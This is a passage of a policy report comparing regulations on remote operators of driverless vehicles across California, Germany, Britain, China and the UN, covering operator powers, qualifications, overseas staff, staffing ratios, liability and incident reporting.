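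| China | National guidance of 2023 and city rules | Guidance issued on a trial basis |
| United Nations | Draft regulation on automated driving systems | Too recent to be in force |

The UN's vehicle forum planned to vote on its draft in June 2026. Countries then have six months to object, so the draft was very unlikely to take effect that year. It mainly covers what a manufacturer must prove through a safety case, audits and reports on vehicles in use. If a vehicle relies on remote help, the safety case should cover that help, but national law would still determine who may work in a control centre.

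### What the operator must be able to do

Germany regulated remote staff early, with a 2021 act and a 2022 ordinance that KBA, the federal motor transport authority, regards as pioneering worldwide. Under the act, every driverless vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off its automated driving from outside and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a parked lorry, it stops, proposes a manoeuvre and waits for approval. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone. The supervisor has to respond to the vehicle's requests and warnings but doesn't have to watch it continuously.

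Britain goes further and makes independence from a supervisor part of the definition of autonomous travel. Under the 2024 act, a vehicle doesn't count as travelling autonomously if somebody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. This is close to the view of Aurora and others that a machine must be safe even when no remote operator responds. The act still gives a licensed operating company general responsibility for detecting problems during a journey and responding to them.

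California's rules are the most specific. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets separate rules for remote assistants and remote drivers. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staffing rules to commercial services. Both kinds of operator must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. A remote assistant in California therefore can't be limited to giving advice, because the car must stop when the assistant orders it to.

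That power is useful only if somebody knows the car should stop. A company must continuously monitor each test car's condition and connection over a redundant network, but software can presumably do this. A car that enters a closed freeway lane without detecting a problem would appear to be working normally.

Since 1 July 2026, California has also required that police, firefighters and dispatchers be able to reach someone with situational awareness of the car within 30 seconds, either on a dedicated phone line or through a voice device on the car. No company could meet this requirement without remote staff. It addresses a real failure, since one call from dispatchers to Waymo during the San Francisco power cut lasted 53 minutes.

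Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to order its cars to leave or avoid it. The deadline applies only to sending the order, so a car stuck at a dark junction could receive it in time and still be blocking a fire engine an hour later.

### Where operators sit and what qualifies them

Germany's newer ordinance covers remote driving, which the 2021 act did not. According to CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, it came into force on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. The requirements are in Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), and they are much stricter than California's:

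| | California, remote assistant | California, remote driver | Germany, remote driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | No restriction | No restriction | In Germany |
| Driving licence | Any valid licence | Held for three years, right class | European licence, held for three years, right class |
| Record and health | No specific standard | At most one penalty point; no drink-driving conviction in ten years | At most three penalty points; as fit as a driver who carries passengers |
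| State permit for the person | No | Yes | No, but the company must name each person |
| Employment | Contractors allowed | Contractors allowed | Must be the company's employee |

In both California and Germany, the company trains its own remote staff. California requires the company to certify each person for each kind of task or request, as Waymo already does. German law lists what the training must cover, including latency, nausea from watching a screen, workload and the loss of situational awareness.

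Technical supervisors in Germany need a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. This should help them understand what has gone wrong with a vehicle, but it may not help them recognise a school bus. California's standard for assistants is lower, and the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin presumably met it, so it wouldn't have prevented that mistake either.

An earlier draft of California's rules would have required each remote assistant to hold a state permit. SFMTA (2025) supported this jointly with San Francisco's police and fire departments. The final rules require permits only for remote drivers, although assistants do nearly all the remote work on robotaxis.

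The rules on fatigue are weak as well. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive at most 11 hours in a 14-hour period, but remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company that uses remote drivers must explain how it will prevent fatigue. The section on remote assistants doesn't mention fatigue, so a twelve-hour shift like Aurora's is allowed, despite the research on how attention fades.

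### The argument over staff abroad

California's draft rules of August 2024 would have required remote staff to be in the state. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, objected that this requirement had no apparent safety benefit and could keep companies from elsewhere out of California. The final rules do not include the requirement. The DMV has since confirmed that a foreign driving licence is valid for this work, so Waymo can keep using its staff in the Philippines.

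San Francisco had asked how police would interview a remote driver abroad or check that they were sober, and whether the driver would need enough English to deal with a fire crew. The Office of Rep. Buddy Carter (2026) published a letter asking the transport secretary to investigate foreign staff, who may not know American signs and laws and are outside American jurisdiction. The only crash the letter mentions involved a truck driver who was in California at the time, so it is not evidence about remote work.

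Unfamiliarity with American road signs is a reasonable objection to overseas operators, but a company can teach and test signs anywhere. Jurisdiction is a stronger objection. After a serious crash, investigators may need to question the operator whose answer sent the car forward, and an American agency can't compel somebody in the Philippines to cooperate. A permit could require the company to keep a record of everything the operator saw and did, and to make the operator available for questioning. These conditions would address most of the concern, although American police still couldn't give the operator a sobriety test.

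As announced in March, Senator Markey's bill would also set standards for where remote assistants work, along with standards for qualifications, latency and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he also asked NHTSA to investigate. Remote staff fall into a gap in American law because the federal government regulates vehicles while the states license drivers. A federal standard would fill that gap, but it should set separate latency limits for remote driving and remote assistance.

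Germany's ordinance expresses latency in a better way, as the distance in metres that the vehicle travels without the operator's control because of the delay in data transmission. A delay of 300 milliseconds means about 4 metres at 50 km/h but less than one at 10 km/h, which shows why a slower car can tolerate a worse connection. However, the definition counts only the transmission delay, and a limit should also include the delay in the equipment itself, which can be longer.

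The German car industry's association, the VDA, wanted looser requirements for remote drivers than the ordinance sets, and separate approval for control stations (Lobbyregister des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). Separate approval would spare assessors repeated work, as it would for ships.

### Three cars per person?

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidance that allows fully driverless taxis in designated areas with remote safety staff, if the city government agrees and each person is responsible for no more than three cars. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty for 3,000 cars on the road, compared with the about 70 it had in February 2026.

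California's rules set no ratio of assistants to vehicles. A company must describe how it decides how many assistants it needs at a given time, and the regulator can presumably question that description. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that an earlier draft would have required manufacturers to assess a maximum number of vehicles and describe it to the DMV. Germany requires a "sufficient" number of remote drivers and withdraws its approval of the operating area if the company no longer has enough. "Sufficient" is much easier to apply to remote drivers than to assistants who answer questions, because remote driving needs roughly one person per moving vehicle.

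An inspector can check a fixed ratio by counting, and the ratio stops a company from saving money by gradually giving each person more cars. It also provides spare capacity. In the worst case of the power-cut example, 1,000 cars needed 333 agents to keep the wait down to half a minute, or about one agent for every three cars.

The drawback is that, in the same example, normal demand keeps only about 25 of those 333 people busy. If the rest watch the cars instead, they may do harm. Bogg and Birrell's volunteers began to micromanage when they had only three cars. The ratio also stays the same whether a car needs help every five minutes or once a week, so a company cannot reduce its staff by improving its software. And however many staff there are, they cannot help cars that have lost their connection, as those in Wuhan probably had.

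A performance requirement would regulate the result instead. For example, the law could require a company to answer nearly all requests from its cars within a minute. The company could meet this with more staff, better software or fewer cars on the road. California's 30-second rule is a requirement of this kind, but it covers only calls from emergency officials. No deadline applies to requests from the cars, although cars waiting for answers blocked the streets in San Francisco.

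A useful response-time requirement would apply to every hour separately. If the law instead required a company to answer 95 per cent of each month's requests within a minute, the company could leave cars stuck all evening and still pass comfortably. In the power-cut example, five hours at the agents' limit would make up only about 2 per cent of the month's answers. The company should also have to show in a rehearsal that it could cope with a large power cut. The requirement would also need a measure of accuracy, because otherwise the cheapest way to comply would be to answer quickly and carelessly.

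The third approach is to license the operating company and hold it responsible for the whole service. Britain has chosen this approach, and its licensed operators will have to show good repute, sound finances and the ability to run the service safely. The approach is flexible because the regulator can consider staffing, software and emergency plans together, and can ask about problems that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed the act.

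Licensing depends on a regulator that can judge what the company tells it. In California, the carmakers' association doubted that the DMV had enough specialists to assess safety cases. San Francisco complained that the rules set no thresholds for a safety case to meet. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* points out that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so each company has to explain which standards it used. A company must also report its average and maximum latency and how it tested that its operations can cope with those delays. Letting companies choose their standards is reasonable while the technology is changing, but it makes a weak safety case hard to reject.

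The best arrangement is probably a company licence that includes a performance requirement. A fixed ratio of operators to cars is a sensible precaution for the first months of a service, when neither the company nor the regulator knows how often the cars will need help. The regulator should loosen the ratio as the company produces evidence of this, because otherwise the company will mostly be paying operators who have little to do.

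### Who is responsible for a mistake

Under Germany's remote-driving ordinance, the person at the controls is legally the driver for as long as they are steering the vehicle or ought to be. A technical supervisor is not the driver. The vehicle's keeper is liable for damage even when not at fault, and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor. Distinguishing drivers from supervisors seems right, because a remote driver has continuous control while a supervisor sees only the moments when the vehicle requests approval.

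Elsewhere the law concentrates on companies:

- In Britain, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The 2024 act also makes it a crime for a licensed operator to give the authorities false safety information or withhold it, which is what a British Cruise would have to fear.
- In Shenzhen, whose driverless car law dates from 2022, the owner or manager of a fully driverless car pays if the car was at fault, and can then claim against the manufacturer for a defect.
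- A Texas law of 2017 treated the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state is adding licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets after robotaxis blocked first responders.
- In California, a company must prove that it can pay for injuries and damage, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. Police can issue it with a notice when a car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty.

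California's regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), has stronger powers than the police. It can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars were blocking streets in August 2023, it had to persuade the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The freeway ban on Waymo in November 2026 looks like one of these new limits, because it removed the cars from the roads where they had failed and let them continue elsewhere.

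### What companies have to report

California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the times when the automated driving switched off or a test driver took over. The DMV abolished these reports in 2026 because they included precautionary and routine interventions and so revealed little about safety. It now collects data on crashes, system failures, hard braking, distance travelled and immobilised vehicles.

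An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. The company must report how long the car was stationary, whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle, and whether several of its cars stopped at the same time. The DMV previously learnt this from social media and the news.

The definition leaves out cars that eventually get an answer from a remote assistant and drive on, even if they block a junction for 20 minutes while they wait. More than 96 per cent of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the power cut ended with the car leaving by itself, so the company would have had to report fewer than 64 of them. The rules would be much better if they covered every stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane, however it ended.

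San Francisco also wanted companies to report how often they met the 30-second deadline for emergency calls. The Assembly's account of the new reports doesn't mention that figure, so the city may have to time the calls itself.

Germany demands more research from remote-driving companies than California does. A company must pay for a scientifically independent study of how remote driving affects road safety and remote drivers, and whether the ordinance's requirements are appropriate. It must send the authorities a report every year and a final one after 36 months, or lose its approval. Legislators could then use the results to replace the trial rules.

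None of these laws seems to require companies to publish how often remote staff help their cars, or how often the staff are wrong. Germany's 2021 act comes closest, requiring a vehicle's keeper to store latency data and the number and times of the manoeuvres that supervisors approve. The KBA can request these records. Companies count interventions differently, as May Mobility told Senator Markey, but a regulator could define what to count, as California has done for immobilisations.
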